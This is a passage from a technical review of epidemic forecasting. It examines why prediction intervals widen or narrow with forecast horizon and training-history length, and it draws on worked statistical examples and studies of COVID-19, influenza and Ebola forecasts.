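Coverage need not fall at longer horizons if current data already contain much of the information about the target date. Most people who will die of COVID-19 next week are already infected, and many have been tested. Bosse and colleagues found no decline in the coverage of death forecasts for Germany and Poland from one to four weeks ahead. The hub ensemble's intervals for deaths covered more than their nominal level at every horizon. The same forecasters' case forecasts for those countries that winter did lose coverage as the horizon lengthened.

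The advantage of predicting deaths from reported cases ends once the horizon exceeds the delay between cases and deaths. One of the German and Polish models used this method. Its intervals were fairly narrow at short horizons but widened rapidly at longer ones, where it had to rely on forecasts of cases.

Meakin and colleagues tested how much uncertainty about future cases matters by rerunning their models of English hospital admissions with the cases later reported instead of forecast cases. This is impossible in real time, but it removes one source of error without changing the rest of the model. At a 14-day horizon, the weighted interval score (WIS) of the model that depended most on cases improved from 9% worse than a no-change baseline to 33% better.

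Much of that model's error at two weeks therefore came from not knowing how transmission would change. But even with perfect knowledge of cases, it did worse than the baseline on some dates, so other parts of the model must also have been wrong. The experiment measured scores rather than coverage, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the gap between 76% and 90% coverage would have closed with better case forecasts.

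Another of their models had the narrowest intervals and the worst coverage at every horizon. It predicted admissions from cases seven days earlier, so beyond a week it needed forecasts of cases, and it used only the median of those forecasts. Ignoring the uncertainty in an input makes intervals too narrow at horizons where that input must itself be forecast. But coverage was already poor within the first week, when the model used only reported cases. Meakin and colleagues suggest that the relationship between cases and admissions may also have changed over time.

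### The recent record

England's forecasts for winter 2024–25 appear to have been better calibrated. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK Health Security Agency's ensemble forecasts of flu and COVID-19 admissions as "well calibrated with observations". The agency published 50% and 90% intervals for each of the next 14 days, but FluSight's coverage was lowest at twice that horizon. The paper averages its scores over all 14 days, so readers can't tell from them whether the intervals widened at the right rate.

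Calibration did not guarantee good scores here either. Kennedy and colleagues reran the agency's models after the season and combined them in every possible group of three. Nationally, the published flu forecasts scored 47% better than these combinations on average, but the COVID-19 forecasts scored 43% worse. The combinations had a slight advantage because they used revised data and the final version of each model.

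A much broader test appeared in April 2026. Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *IDOBE*, cut more than a century of surveillance data into 10,799 separate outbreaks of 13 diseases, including smallpox, measles, COVID-19 and influenza. They then tested 11 forecasting methods one to four weeks ahead as each outbreak progressed. To compare outbreaks of different sizes, they divided each WIS by the observed count. The table in their paper gives these averages, where lower is better:

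- ARIMA, a standard statistical method based on recent values and errors, went from 4.0 at one week to 9.1 at four.
- Exponential smoothing went from 4.1 to 7.4.
- The Temporal Fusion Transformer went from 2.7 to 3.9.
- A multilayer perceptron, which is a simple feedforward network, went from 3.4 to 3.5.

The perceptron's score was nearly constant across horizons, but this does not show that its intervals widened correctly. It scored clearly worse than the transformer at one week, so it may have made poor use of the latest data, which matter most at short horizons. At four weeks it had the best score of all 11 methods.

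Rankings also changed with the phase of the outbreak. Exponential smoothing scored best before the peak, and the transformer did better after it. The perceptron and similar networks did well in both phases. Most of the outbreaks rose steeply and declined more slowly, so forecasters had less time to learn from the data before the peak.

These results do not show that neural networks are inherently better at longer horizons, because the benchmark cannot separate the effect of a model's design from the effect of its training data. Adiga and colleagues trained the networks on thousands of other outbreaks but fitted the two statistical methods only to the outbreak in progress, sometimes with just eight weeks of data.

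The scores also need careful interpretation because dividing by the observed count gives great weight to weeks with very few cases. The WIS formula printed in the paper also lacks a pair of brackets, which would multiply the penalty for a miss by 2/α, or 40 for a 95% interval. If the benchmark's software does the same, the scores mostly measure misses and hardly measure width. That might explain why the perceptron's average score is about five times its average percentage error. A WIS normally exceeds the error of the median forecast only when the intervals are extremely wide.

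IDOBE reports scores and point errors but not coverage. Its results can therefore show that forecasts get worse at longer horizons, but not whether the intervals were too narrow, were off-centre or missed sudden changes.

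## Why do intervals often narrow when a forecaster is trained on more history?

A longer history usually narrows a prediction interval because it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. This effect is largest when the forecaster has little data and is predicting far ahead. More history can also narrow the interval by allowing a better model or a more reliable estimate of the noise.

### A straight line through weekly log counts

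The simplest forecaster for an epidemic with constant growth fits a straight line to the logarithms of the last n weekly counts and extends it. Suppose the log counts scatter independently around the true line with standard deviation s. A forecast h weeks ahead then has three sources of error:

- The count in the forecast week scatters around the line, with variance $s^2$.
- The height of the fitted line at the middle of the data is an average of n noisy points, so its variance is $s^2/n$.
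- The slope, which is the estimated growth rate, has variance $12s^2/[n(n^2-1)]$. The forecast date is $h+(n-1)/2$ weeks from the middle of the data, and an error in the slope grows in proportion to that distance.

These errors are independent, so their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}=s^2\left[1+\frac1n+\frac{12\left(h+\frac{n-1}{2}\right)^2}{n(n^2-1)}\right]$$

With s = 0.2, the standard deviation of the forecast log count is as follows:

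| Weeks of history | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | 8 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Increasing the history from 5 to 20 weeks nearly halves the standard deviation for forecasts four weeks ahead, from 0.44 to 0.23. For forecasts one week ahead, it falls only from 0.29 to 0.22, because most of what remains is noise in the forecast week itself, which keeps the standard deviation from falling below 0.20 however much history is added.

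More history also makes the interval widen more slowly as the horizon grows. With five weeks of data, the eight-week-ahead interval is 2.3 times as wide on the log scale as the one-week-ahead interval, but with 50 weeks the two are almost equally wide. This near-flat pattern depends on the assumption that growth is constant. If process noise also moves the log count from week to week, the floor rises with the horizon. If growth changes, a long history can produce a narrow interval around the wrong trend.

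Extra weeks of data improve the estimated growth rate faster than the square-root rule suggests. Under that rule, four times the data would halve the estimate's standard deviation. Going from 5 to 20 weeks instead cuts it by a factor of about eight, from 0.063 to 0.008 a week, because the fitted line also covers a longer period. If the history is much shorter than the horizon, doubling it removes about seven eighths of the forecast variance due to uncertain parameters. Once the history is much longer than the horizon, that variance is close to $4s^2/n$ whatever the horizon, so the corresponding standard deviation follows the square-root rule.

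Morris's regression is Bayesian, so its parameters start with a prior distribution, and each observation adds to their precision, which is the inverse of the variance. The square-root rule did hold in that regression, where ten times the data cut the parameters' contribution from 0.44 to 0.14, because the extra points fell in the same range as the original ones. Ten times as many weeks of case counts would lengthen the line, which would cut the standard deviation of the estimated growth rate by a factor of about 32.

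A Bayesian neural network's intervals narrow for a similar reason. Its training objective rewards weight distributions that fit the data and penalizes departures from the prior. The reward is a sum over observations, so it grows relative to the penalty as data are added. With enough data, the best weight distributions are narrow.

Intervals from networks that rely on dropout may not narrow in this way. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units in each run, and the spread between runs serves as the estimate of parameter uncertainty. Morris notes the objection that this estimate does not shrink as the training data grow.

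### Smaller residuals and lighter tails

More history can also lower the floor if it makes a better model possible. Suppose daily reports dip every weekend. Eight days of data contain only one weekend, so a forecaster cannot tell a regular dip from a random one, but ten weeks are enough to estimate the pattern. If the residual standard deviation is 0.20 and the weekend pattern accounts for 0.12 of it, then modelling the pattern leaves

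$$\sqrt{0.20^2-0.12^2}=0.16$$

Narrower intervals reflect better forecasts only if errors on new data shrink too. Adding parameters makes almost any model fit its training data more closely, whether or not it forecasts better.

The final reason intervals narrow is that forecasters have to estimate s from the residuals. With five weeks of data and two fitted parameters, the estimate rests on only three independent pieces of information and may, by chance, be much too small. The standard remedy is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with a quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal distribution, so the multiplier is larger when n is small and falls toward 1.96 as n grows. The next table gives four-week-ahead 95% intervals around a median of 100 cases for a forecaster whose estimate of s is 0.2.

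| Weeks of history | t multiplier | Interval if s is known | Interval if s is estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.18 | 42 to 236 | 25 to 403 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 58 to 173 | 52 to 191 |
| 20 | 2.10 | 64 to 157 | 62 to 162 |
| 50 | 2.01 | 66 to 151 | 66 to 152 |

On the log scale, going from 5 to 20 weeks of data narrows the interval with estimated noise by 65%. The smaller standard deviation alone would narrow it by 47%, and the smaller multiplier removes a third of the remaining width. If a forecaster kept the multiplier at 1.96 with only five weeks of data, the intervals would cover 86% of outcomes instead of 95%.

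The change in multiplier mostly affects the outer intervals. As the history grows from 5 to 20 weeks, the multiplier falls from 4.54 to 2.55 for a 98% interval, but only from 0.76 to 0.69 for a 50% interval.

### Why some intervals widen as data accumulate

An interval that leaves out parameter uncertainty can widen with more history, because noise estimates from small samples tend to be too low. In one version of the example, Morris estimates the variance as the average squared residual. For a straight line fitted to n points, this estimate is on average (n − 2)/n of the true variance, which is 60% with 5 points, 80% with 10 and 98% with 100.

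Suppose the true s is 0.2 and the forecaster uses 1.96 times this estimate of s as the margin at every horizon. The estimate averages 0.14 with 5 weeks of data and 0.19 with 20, so the interval widens by about 31%, while the correct interval narrows by more than half. Coverage at four weeks ahead rises from 46% to 88%, so the widening is an improvement, but the interval is still too narrow.

Dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − 2 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, but it doesn't add the missing parameter uncertainty. This correction is also hard to apply to a neural network, which may have more weights than observations and no obvious number to subtract.

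When Morris combined the two kinds of uncertainty, the underestimated noise and the large parameter uncertainty at small sample sizes partly offset each other. In almost all cases, the combined estimate was closer to the true uncertainty than either part alone. The total width of a forecaster's intervals can therefore fall, rise or stay about the same as data accumulate, depending on which part changes faster.

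### Four more days of data in China

Prediction intervals for early COVID-19 forecasts in China narrowed most clearly in the province with the largest outbreak. In *Real-time forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic in China*, Roosa, Lee and colleagues (2020) made new forecasts of cumulative confirmed cases each day from February 5 to February 9, 2020. Their data began on January 22, so each forecast used 15 to 19 daily figures. They fitted three growth curves and refitted each one to 200 simulated datasets with Poisson noise. They then simulated 30 noisy futures from each refitted curve and used the middle 95% of the simulated values as the prediction interval.

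In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, the intervals for 5, 10 and 15 days ahead all narrowed as the training history grew. For the rest of China, the 15-day intervals narrowed, but the 5-day and 10-day intervals kept roughly the same width.

The straight-line formula, applied to daily data, gives a similar ordering. Going from 15 to 19 points should narrow the interval by 6% at 5 days, 10% at 10 days and 14% at 15 days. The formula is only a rough guide because the growth curves bend and the data are cumulative, but it suggests that the effect of four extra days of data would be easiest to notice at the longest horizon.

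Roosa and colleagues attribute the weaker pattern outside Hubei partly to smaller case counts and to intervals that were already narrower. They also think forecasts are more uncertain before an epidemic starts to level off. As with Zika in Brazil, the final size is hard to estimate until then. In Hubei, uncertainty about the final-size parameter fell sharply over the five days. A few days of data from around the time an epidemic starts to level off can therefore narrow an interval much more than the same number of days earlier.

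These forecasts can't easily show whether the narrowing was justified, because on February 12 China began counting cases that doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test, and Hubei's total jumped the next day.

### Ten models with short and long histories

In a larger comparison, *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026), intervals narrowed with more history in most models but not in those that ignore older data. The team used ten models to forecast daily US cases in three waves. They trained each model on six windows of 10 days, spaced 10 days apart, and on six windows that started on the same day and lasted 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 days.

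The intervals come from 300 noisy copies of each training series, made by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 20% of each daily count. Each model was refitted to every copy, and its 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting forecast curves. The table gives the average width of these intervals over a 10-day horizon, in thousands of daily cases. Each cell lists the width for the 10-day training windows first, then the width for the longer ones. The SIR model moves people from susceptible to infectious to recovered, and Holt's method is exponential smoothing with a trend.

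| Model | Summer 2020 | Winter 2020–21 | Summer and autumn 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 71, then 25 | 216, then 76 | 134, then 83 |
| Holt's method | 134, then 52 | 423, then 246 | 285, then 96 |
| ARIMA | 58, then 40 | 222, then 143 | 130, then 89 |
| Random walk with drift | 90, then 90 | 285, then 304 | 180, then 184 |
| Exponential growth | 105, then 113 | 321, then 363 | 190, then 231 |
| Last count carried forward | 49, then 46 | 158, then 155 | 99, then 94 |

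The last row is a benchmark, separate from the ten models. Eight of the ten had narrower intervals with the longer windows in all three waves. The two exceptions, the random walk with drift and the exponential growth model, estimate their trends from the latest seven daily changes, so an 80-day window gives them no more information about the trend than a 10-day window.

These two models and the benchmark also help to rule out the possibility that longer windows had narrower intervals only because they ended when cases were lower, which could happen because intervals in case counts are wider when there are more cases. The width of the benchmark's interval is proportional to the last day's count, and it changed by only 2% to 7%, so case levels at the forecast dates were similar.

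The SIR intervals narrowed by 65%, 65% and 38% in the three waves. The parameter terms in the formula predict a narrowing of about 70% for a straight line fitted to log counts, so the reduction in parameter uncertainty is large enough that it could explain the SIR result.

It is also the only one of the three explanations that is possible under this method, because Karami and colleagues fixed the noise at 20%. A better fit could not reduce the noise, and a longer history could not improve the estimate of it. They chose 20% to produce moderate variation, not to match the data. Judging by the SIR model's errors within its longer training windows, the real scatter was roughly a tenth of the daily count in the first wave and two fifths in the third, when reports were much more erratic. A different noise level would change all the widths by a similar proportion, so the comparison between short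 and long windows is more informative than the widths themselves.

### Intervals without a floor

The SIR intervals in that comparison could keep narrowing because their width had no lower limit. Karami and colleagues added noise to the training data but not to the forecasts, so the intervals reflect uncertainty in the fitted curve but not the noise in a day's reported count. The benchmark's interval shows how large that noise can be. It comes entirely from 20% noise on a single day's count, and in the first wave, with the longer windows, it was 46,000 cases wide, nearly twice the width of the SIR interval.

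In the straight-line example, leaving out the forecast week's noise lowers coverage only slightly when data are scarce. With five weeks of history, a four-week-ahead interval based on parameter uncertainty alone covers 92% of outcomes. Coverage falls to 67% with 20 weeks and 44% with 50, even though the model is correct.

This may explain part of what happened to the SIR model. Coverage of its 95% intervals fell from 97% with the short windows to 75% with the long ones in the first wave, from 98% to 62% in the second, and from 62% to 37% in the third. At least some of the narrowing was therefore unwarranted.

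An earlier paper by Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, estimated the noise from each fit instead of fixing it. Its non-Bayesian intervals also had no minimum width, because they came only from the spread of refitted curves. Karami, Luo and colleagues found that Bayesian methods usually described uncertainty better, especially when data were sparse or noisy. They expect the two approaches to converge as data accumulate. This makes sense for the parameters, because the prior matters less with more data, but the intervals need not converge if only one approach includes the noise in future counts.

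The 2026 study also made 30-day forecasts, but only from the longer windows, so it can't show how much history helps at that horizon. The SIR intervals were wider than at 10 days in every wave, averaging 44,000, 95,000 and 109,000 cases. The exponential growth model's intervals averaged between 0.6 million and 1.6 million. Its trend depends on just two counts a week apart, so with 20% noise, the upper end of its day-30 interval is roughly 14 times the median. Older data could have made the trend more certain, but the model does not use them.

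### More history or a later date?

None of these comparisons fully separates the length of the history from the date of the forecast. Roosa and colleagues started every history on the same day, so each extra day of data also moved the forecast a day later in the epidemic. Karami and colleagues did the same with their windows of 30 to 80 days. They also averaged the widths over all six lengths, so their tables can't show whether 80 days gave narrower intervals than 30. A cleaner test would keep the forecast date fixed and extend the history further back.

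A comparison for Illinois has the same problem. Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Inference for the Transmission Dynamics of COVID-19*, trained a model on the first 20, 40 or 60 days after the state's 100th confirmed case and forecast all the remaining days. With 20 days of data, the median forecast was too low, but the 95% interval contained the observed counts. With 60 days, the median matched the counts well.

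Part of the improvement probably came from the training data ending later, since the reproduction number rebounded around April 21 and the 20-day data could not show this. The longer histories also left fewer days to forecast, so the 60-day version avoided the longest horizons. For forecasts up to about ten days ahead, all three versions were reasonably accurate.

The Illinois study is weaker evidence about width, because Zhou and Ji report no widths and cut off the tops of the intervals in their plot. The upper ends were huge because the model extrapolates a trend in the transmission rate. If that trend is wrong, the error in the growth rate increases each day, and the error in the log count grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Extra history should help this kind of forecast most, provided the trend continues.

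*Dynamic calibration with approximate Bayesian computation for a microsimulation of disease spread* reports a similar pattern for a detailed simulation of COVID-19. Nine-week forecasts from the early fitting windows were much more uncertain than those from later ones. Here too, the later forecasts used more data and started at a different point in the epidemic.

The phase of an epidemic can change interval width even when the amount of data stays the same. Bhatia, Lassmann and colleagues (2021), in *Using digital surveillance tools for near real-time mapping of the risk*, forecast Ebola cases in West Africa up to four weeks ahead. Their main analysis always estimated transmission from the latest two weeks of data. The forecasts were most uncertain when the epidemic was stable and least uncertain when it was growing. Coverage of the 95% intervals was 67% in stable periods, 40% during decline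 and 31% during growth.

Some of this pattern comes from how the phases were defined. Bhatia and colleagues called the epidemic stable whenever the 95% interval for the reproduction number included 1, and a wide interval is more likely to include 1. Still, the low coverage during growth shows that a narrow interval early in an outbreak does not necessarily mean the data are informative. Their model also did moderately better with shorter windows, the opposite of what the straight-line formula would predict for an epidemic with constant growth.

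## When does a longer history make an interval too narrow?

Influenza intervals based on nine years of data from one Chinese county were less than a quarter as wide as intervals based on only the last four years, and the observed case counts fell outside the narrower intervals far more often. In *Trends in epidemics pertaining to notifiable infectious diseases in China*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a seasonal ARIMA model to each training period and forecast monthly cases in Ziyang County, Shaanxi province, for 2022 and 2023.

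| | Trained on 2013–2021 | Trained on 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average width of 95% intervals | 196 cases | 882 cases |
| Coverage | 63% | 92% |
| Average absolute error | 130 cases | 127 cases |
| Root mean squared error | 214 cases | 216 cases |

If errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval 196 cases wide implies a standard deviation of 50 cases, and one 882 wide implies 225. The actual errors had a standard deviation of about 215 with either training window. The longer history therefore hardly changed the forecasts' accuracy, but it produced an interval that implied errors about a quarter of their actual size. Xu and colleagues describe their forecasts as robust to the choice of training window, which is true of the central forecasts but not of the intervals.

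The comparison is only suggestive because it covers one small county and 24 test months, so the two coverage figures correspond to 9 misses and 2. Reported influenza also rose sharply after 2019, and 2020 and 2021 make up half of the short window but less than a quarter of the long one.

The two models also had different forms, because software chose the best-fitting one for each window. Apart from their seasonal terms, the short-window model is a random walk and the long-window model is equivalent to exponential smoothing. Over 24 months, a random walk's intervals are on average 3.4 times as wide as its one-month interval. For exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2 on the latest observation, the ratio is only 1.2. The difference in form could explain much of the difference in width if the published widths are for forecasts up to 24 months ahead, which the paper does not specify.

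The county's forecasts of hand, foot and mouth disease support this explanation and show that a long history does not always produce narrow intervals. The model for that disease used all nine years of data but also had the random-walk form, and its intervals were 515 cases wide although its root mean squared error was only 29.

### Calm years in the noise estimate

Most forecasters estimate a single noise level from the whole training period. If the early years were calm and the recent ones volatile, the estimate falls between the two and is too low for the present.

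Suppose errors in the log count had a standard deviation of 0.1 in quiet years and 0.3 in the latest year, which was volatile. With four quiet years and one volatile one, the combined estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\times0.1^2+1\times0.3^2}{5}}=0.16$$

The next table shows 95% intervals around a median of 100 cases and how often they would contain the actual count if the coming year is also volatile.

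| Quiet years before the volatile one | Estimated SD | Interval | Coverage next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 56 to 180 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 65 to 155 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 73 to 137 | 71% |
| 9 | 0.13 | 77 to 130 | 62% |

A check against the full history would not reveal the problem. If the history has four quiet years and one volatile year, the interval covers almost every observation in the quiet years and 71% in the volatile one, so its average coverage is 94%.

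Rising case numbers can also make the interval too narrow, even if percentage errors stay constant. Xu and colleagues modelled raw counts, so a typical error of 30% would be 6 cases in a month with 20 cases and 60 in a month with 200. Including early years with few reported cases would then lower the noise estimate. Working on the log scale, or with a negative binomial distribution, would remove much of this effect but would not correct for a change in percentage volatility.

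### Growing certainty about the wrong value

More data reduces the random error in a parameter estimate but not the bias from a wrong model. For an estimate from n independent observations, the mean squared error is

$$b^2+\frac{v}{n}$$

where b is the bias and v/n is the variance. The usual interval includes only v/n. As n grows, it shrinks around whichever value makes the wrong model fit best.

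In an epidemic, the bias can grow as well. Suppose weekly growth slows steadily, by 0.01 each week, but the forecaster fits a straight line to the log counts, as in the previous section. The noise has a known standard deviation of 0.2. The fitted growth rate is the true rate at the middle of the training window, which becomes more outdated as the window lengthens. Four weeks ahead, the results are as follows:

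| Weeks of history | Stated SD of the log forecast | Median forecast too high by | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 19% | 93% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 38% | 79% |
| 15 | 0.24 | 67% | 45% |
| 20 | 0.23 | 111% | 10% |

Estimating the noise from the residuals would help a little, because the line fits a curved series badly and the residuals grow. With 20 weeks of history, coverage would rise to about 30%.

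Forecasts of the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic in West Africa often had this bias. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reviewed 66 modelling studies. Of 22 models that assumed no change in the response, 18 predicted too many cases. Forecasts that restrained growth, for example with a decay term, had average percentage errors about 90% lower after adjustment for date and horizon.

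Parameter intervals can be narrow even when this kind of error is present. *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* fitted two growth curves to 400 simulated epidemics. The logistic curve gave some of the narrowest confidence intervals for the growth rate, but they contained the true value only 43% of the time. Intervals from the more flexible Richards curve contained it 65% of the time. The shape of the curves explains only part of the shortfall, because the intervals also left out process noise.

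*A novel sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic waves* models the first 28 weeks of an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as a series of overlapping smaller outbreaks. It estimates the size of the first outbreak within a narrow range, 232 to 275 cases, but several of the latest weekly counts were well above the 95% prediction interval. The paper attributes this to a recent change in how the epidemic was spreading.

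### When the old data describe a different epidemic

A model that fits past data well can still forecast poorly if conditions change. In Ziyang, national changes to influenza surveillance in 2017 and wider use of rapid tests from 2020 probably raised the share of infections that doctors reported. China then lifted its COVID-19 restrictions, and influenza rebounded in 2023 in a population that had recently had less exposure to it. Neither training window contained that rebound, and the short-window intervals covered more of it only because they were wider.

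A sudden change in testing raises the estimated variability of case counts, but it raises it less when the training history is long. Suppose weekly changes in the log count have a standard deviation of 0.10, and a new test doubles reported cases in a single week. If the forecaster treats the jump as ordinary noise, the estimated standard deviation rises to 0.14 with one year of data but only to 0.11 with five.

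Changes in behaviour are harder to see than a new test because nobody records them. In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) estimated them indirectly, using a model in which people take more precautions when infections are common. They fitted the model to COVID-19 hospitalisation data from four US states, using 90, 120 or 150 days of history.

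The 95% bands narrowed as the history lengthened. In California, they contained the observed infections for the first 60 to 90 days, but the forecasts then missed the timing and size of the second peak. With 90 days of data, the fitted model implied a single large wave followed by decline. With 120 or 150 days, it implied repeated waves, and the forecasts matched the second wave slightly better. This improvement was too small to justify the narrower bands. Hong and colleagues suggest that one statewide response could not represent regions with different policies. Their bands also reflect only uncertainty about disease parameters such as the infectious period, and omit the noise that would set a minimum width.

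### Counting the same information more than once

Errors in neighbouring weeks are usually correlated. If the correlation between successive errors is ρ and fades geometrically with distance, n observations determine an average about as well as

$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, 100 weeks are worth about 11. A forecaster who ignores this will state a standard error one third of its correct size, and a longer history will not change that ratio.

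With cumulative counts, the ratio gets worse as the history grows. An error in week one remains in every later total, so the errors in the week 30 and week 39 totals have a correlation of 0.88 even if the weekly errors are independent. Suppose weekly counts vary independently around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and an analyst estimates the weekly average either by averaging the weekly counts or by fitting a straight line from zero to the running total by least squares.

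| Weeks of data | True standard error, weekly counts | True standard error, running total | Standard error that least squares reports for the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.14 |

The two estimates are almost equally accurate, but the standard error that least squares gives for the running total is a sixth of the true one after 10 weeks and a twelfth after 40.

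King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, tested the practice on simulated Ebola outbreaks. They generated 500 series of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise, with a reproduction number of 1.4. They fitted a deterministic model, which leaves out chance in transmission, to both the weekly and the cumulative counts. With cumulative counts, nominal 99% confidence intervals for the reproduction number contained the true value only about 25% of the time, a miss ratio of 75 (75% missed against a nominal 1%). The estimates showed little bias with either kind of data, so checking their average accuracy would not have exposed the problem. A second experiment, in the preprint *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (2014), used ordinary least squares and also gave intervals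 that were far too narrow.

Those intervals are for a parameter, but King and colleagues give three reasons why forecasts from such a fit are also overconfident. First, the parameter estimates are falsely precise. Second, running totals are smooth, so the fit greatly underestimates reporting noise. Third, a deterministic model leaves out process noise, so its intervals widen too slowly with the horizon. For Sierra Leone, a model with random transmission fitted to weekly counts gave much wider forecasts.

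Published studies of the real epidemic show the same difference. Chretien and colleagues found that 95% intervals for the reproduction number were typically about 85% narrower in models fitted to cumulative counts. The comparison covers only 16 estimates from a few papers, which also differed in other ways.

Assuming Poisson noise is another way to overstate the information in the data. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* compared a Poisson method with one that estimates the scatter beyond Poisson noise. The central estimates were identical by construction, but for influenza and COVID-19 the Poisson intervals were too narrow to distinguish from the central estimate on a plot.

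### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for outdated data is a shorter training window. *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* used only the latest 21 days of COVID-19 infections, to balance the size of the training set against changes in how the disease was spreading. Such a short window cannot show a seasonal pattern. *Online detection and quantification of epidemics* requires at least a year of data to detect influenza epidemics, and notes that models of influenza mortality typically use the previous five years.

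The best window length depends on the disease. *Disease surveillance based on Internet-based linear models* compared windows of 52, 104 and 156 weeks in Australia. For one-week estimates of influenza, the lowest error was 0.41 with 52 weeks and 0.68 with 156. For mosquito-borne Ross River virus, it was 0.39 with 52 weeks and 0.29 with 156. In Mozambique, *Infectious disease forecasting to support public health* found that averaging the same week over the past two years gave the most accurate simple baseline for malaria and diarrhoeal diseases. Both studies chose windows by the accuracy of the central forecasts, but two windows can be almost equal on that measure and have very different coverage, as Ziyang shows.

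Like coverage checks, tests of windows on past data overlap with one another. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) moved a 400-day window forward one day at a time, so neighbouring windows shared 399 days. The paper does not count their results as independent replications.

Discounting is a gentler remedy, because it gives old data less weight instead of dropping them. Hong and colleagues halved the weight of an observation about every 35 days, so 90 days of history carry as much total weight as 42 days at full weight, and 150 days carry as much as 48. Extra history soon adds almost nothing, which keeps a very long window from producing false certainty but also limits how precisely the model can estimate anything that is stable. The small gain in weight also suggests that their bands narrowed largely because the later forecasts started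 at a different point in the epidemic.

A third option is to let parameters change over time. If the growth rate can drift, its estimate depends mainly on recent weeks, without a fixed cutoff. However, an interval that allows for continued drift widens quickly with the horizon. Modelling what causes the drift can limit it. Hong and colleagues' behavioural model had errors 31% to 56% lower than those of a standard seasonal model in Texas, Arizona and California at horizons of 60 and 90 days, but it was no better overall in Colorado.

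If the date of a change is known, the forecaster can put a break in the model there, so that the level or noise can jump while the seasonal pattern is still estimated from all the data. *Scalable model selection for count time series with structural breaks* (2026) applied models of this kind to organ transplants during and after COVID-19. Anything that changed at the break must be re-estimated from data after it, so intervals should be wide at first. The model also needs some allowance for future breaks. Forecasters can instead keep the model unchanged and widen its intervals after recent misses, as a later section explains.

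### When the longer history is better

Influenza forecasts in Shenzhen improved with every increase in the training window. In *Generalized additive model integrating multi-source data for short-term influenza forecasting in Shenzhen*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) predicted the weekly share of positive tests one to three weeks ahead. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation that the forecasts explained.

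| Training window | R² across the three horizons |
|---|---|
| 28 weeks | 0.49 to 0.66 |
| 52 weeks | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| 78 weeks | 0.74 to 0.85 |

Li and colleagues give three reasons. A larger sample makes the model's fitted curves more stable. A 78-week window also includes the change from a quiet season to the next epidemic, which shorter windows can miss. Finally, they judge that the extra information outweighed the noise from older observations.

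This result is compatible with the one from Ziyang because the Shenzhen data began in mid-February 2023. Even the longest window lay within the post-pandemic period and was much shorter than Ziyang's "short" window of four years. Li and colleagues did not report interval coverage, so their study supports using longer histories to improve accuracy but does not establish whether the intervals had the right width.

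More history can improve coverage even as intervals narrow. In the first US COVID-19 wave that Karami and colleagues studied, 10-day forecasts from the Gompertz model, an S-shaped growth curve, had intervals 37% narrower when the model was fitted to 30 to 80 days of data instead of 10. Coverage still rose from 25% to 67% because typical errors fell by two thirds. Ten days of data are probably too few to show where such a curve will level off. The benefit was not reliable, however, and in the second wave coverage fell from 22% to 15%.

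A short window can also make intervals too narrow if the recent past was calm. Suppose the volatile year in the earlier example came first and four quiet years followed. A forecaster who keeps only the quiet years will issue an interval of 82 to 122, which covers 49% of outcomes if volatility returns. Keeping all five years raises coverage to 71%.

Excluding an unusual season from the training data has the same effect as choosing a window that misses it. *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting* trained its models on 25 influenza seasons and excluded the pandemic season of 2009–10. This exclusion is reasonable for forecasting an ordinary winter, but the resulting intervals do not account for another pandemic.

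## What happens when the extra training data come from other places, diseases or simulations?

In autumn 2023, forecasters of US flu admissions had only one normal season of data. Hospitals began reporting flu admissions to CDC's national system in 2020, but there was very little flu during the next two years. Forecasters facing a new disease have even less data. They usually borrow data from other places, other measures of the same disease, other diseases or simulated epidemics. Studies of borrowed data mostly measure whether forecasts became more accurate, and fewer show whether the intervals had the right width.

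### What pooling assumes

Pooling treats different series as if they shared the same dynamics. Suppose fifty places each have five weeks of data, and a forecaster estimates the weekly growth rate by fitting a straight line to the log counts, with noise of 0.2 as in the earlier example. The estimate from one place's data has a standard deviation of 0.063. If all fifty places had the same growth rate, averaging their estimates would reduce the standard deviation to 0.009.

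If the true rates vary between places with a standard deviation of 0.03, the average misses a typical place's rate by about 0.031. That is half the error of the local estimate, so pooling still improves the forecast. But a forecaster who assumes identical rates will state an uncertainty of 0.009, and their 95% intervals will contain a place's true growth rate only 43% of the time. Adding more places shrinks the stated uncertainty further but hardly changes the error.

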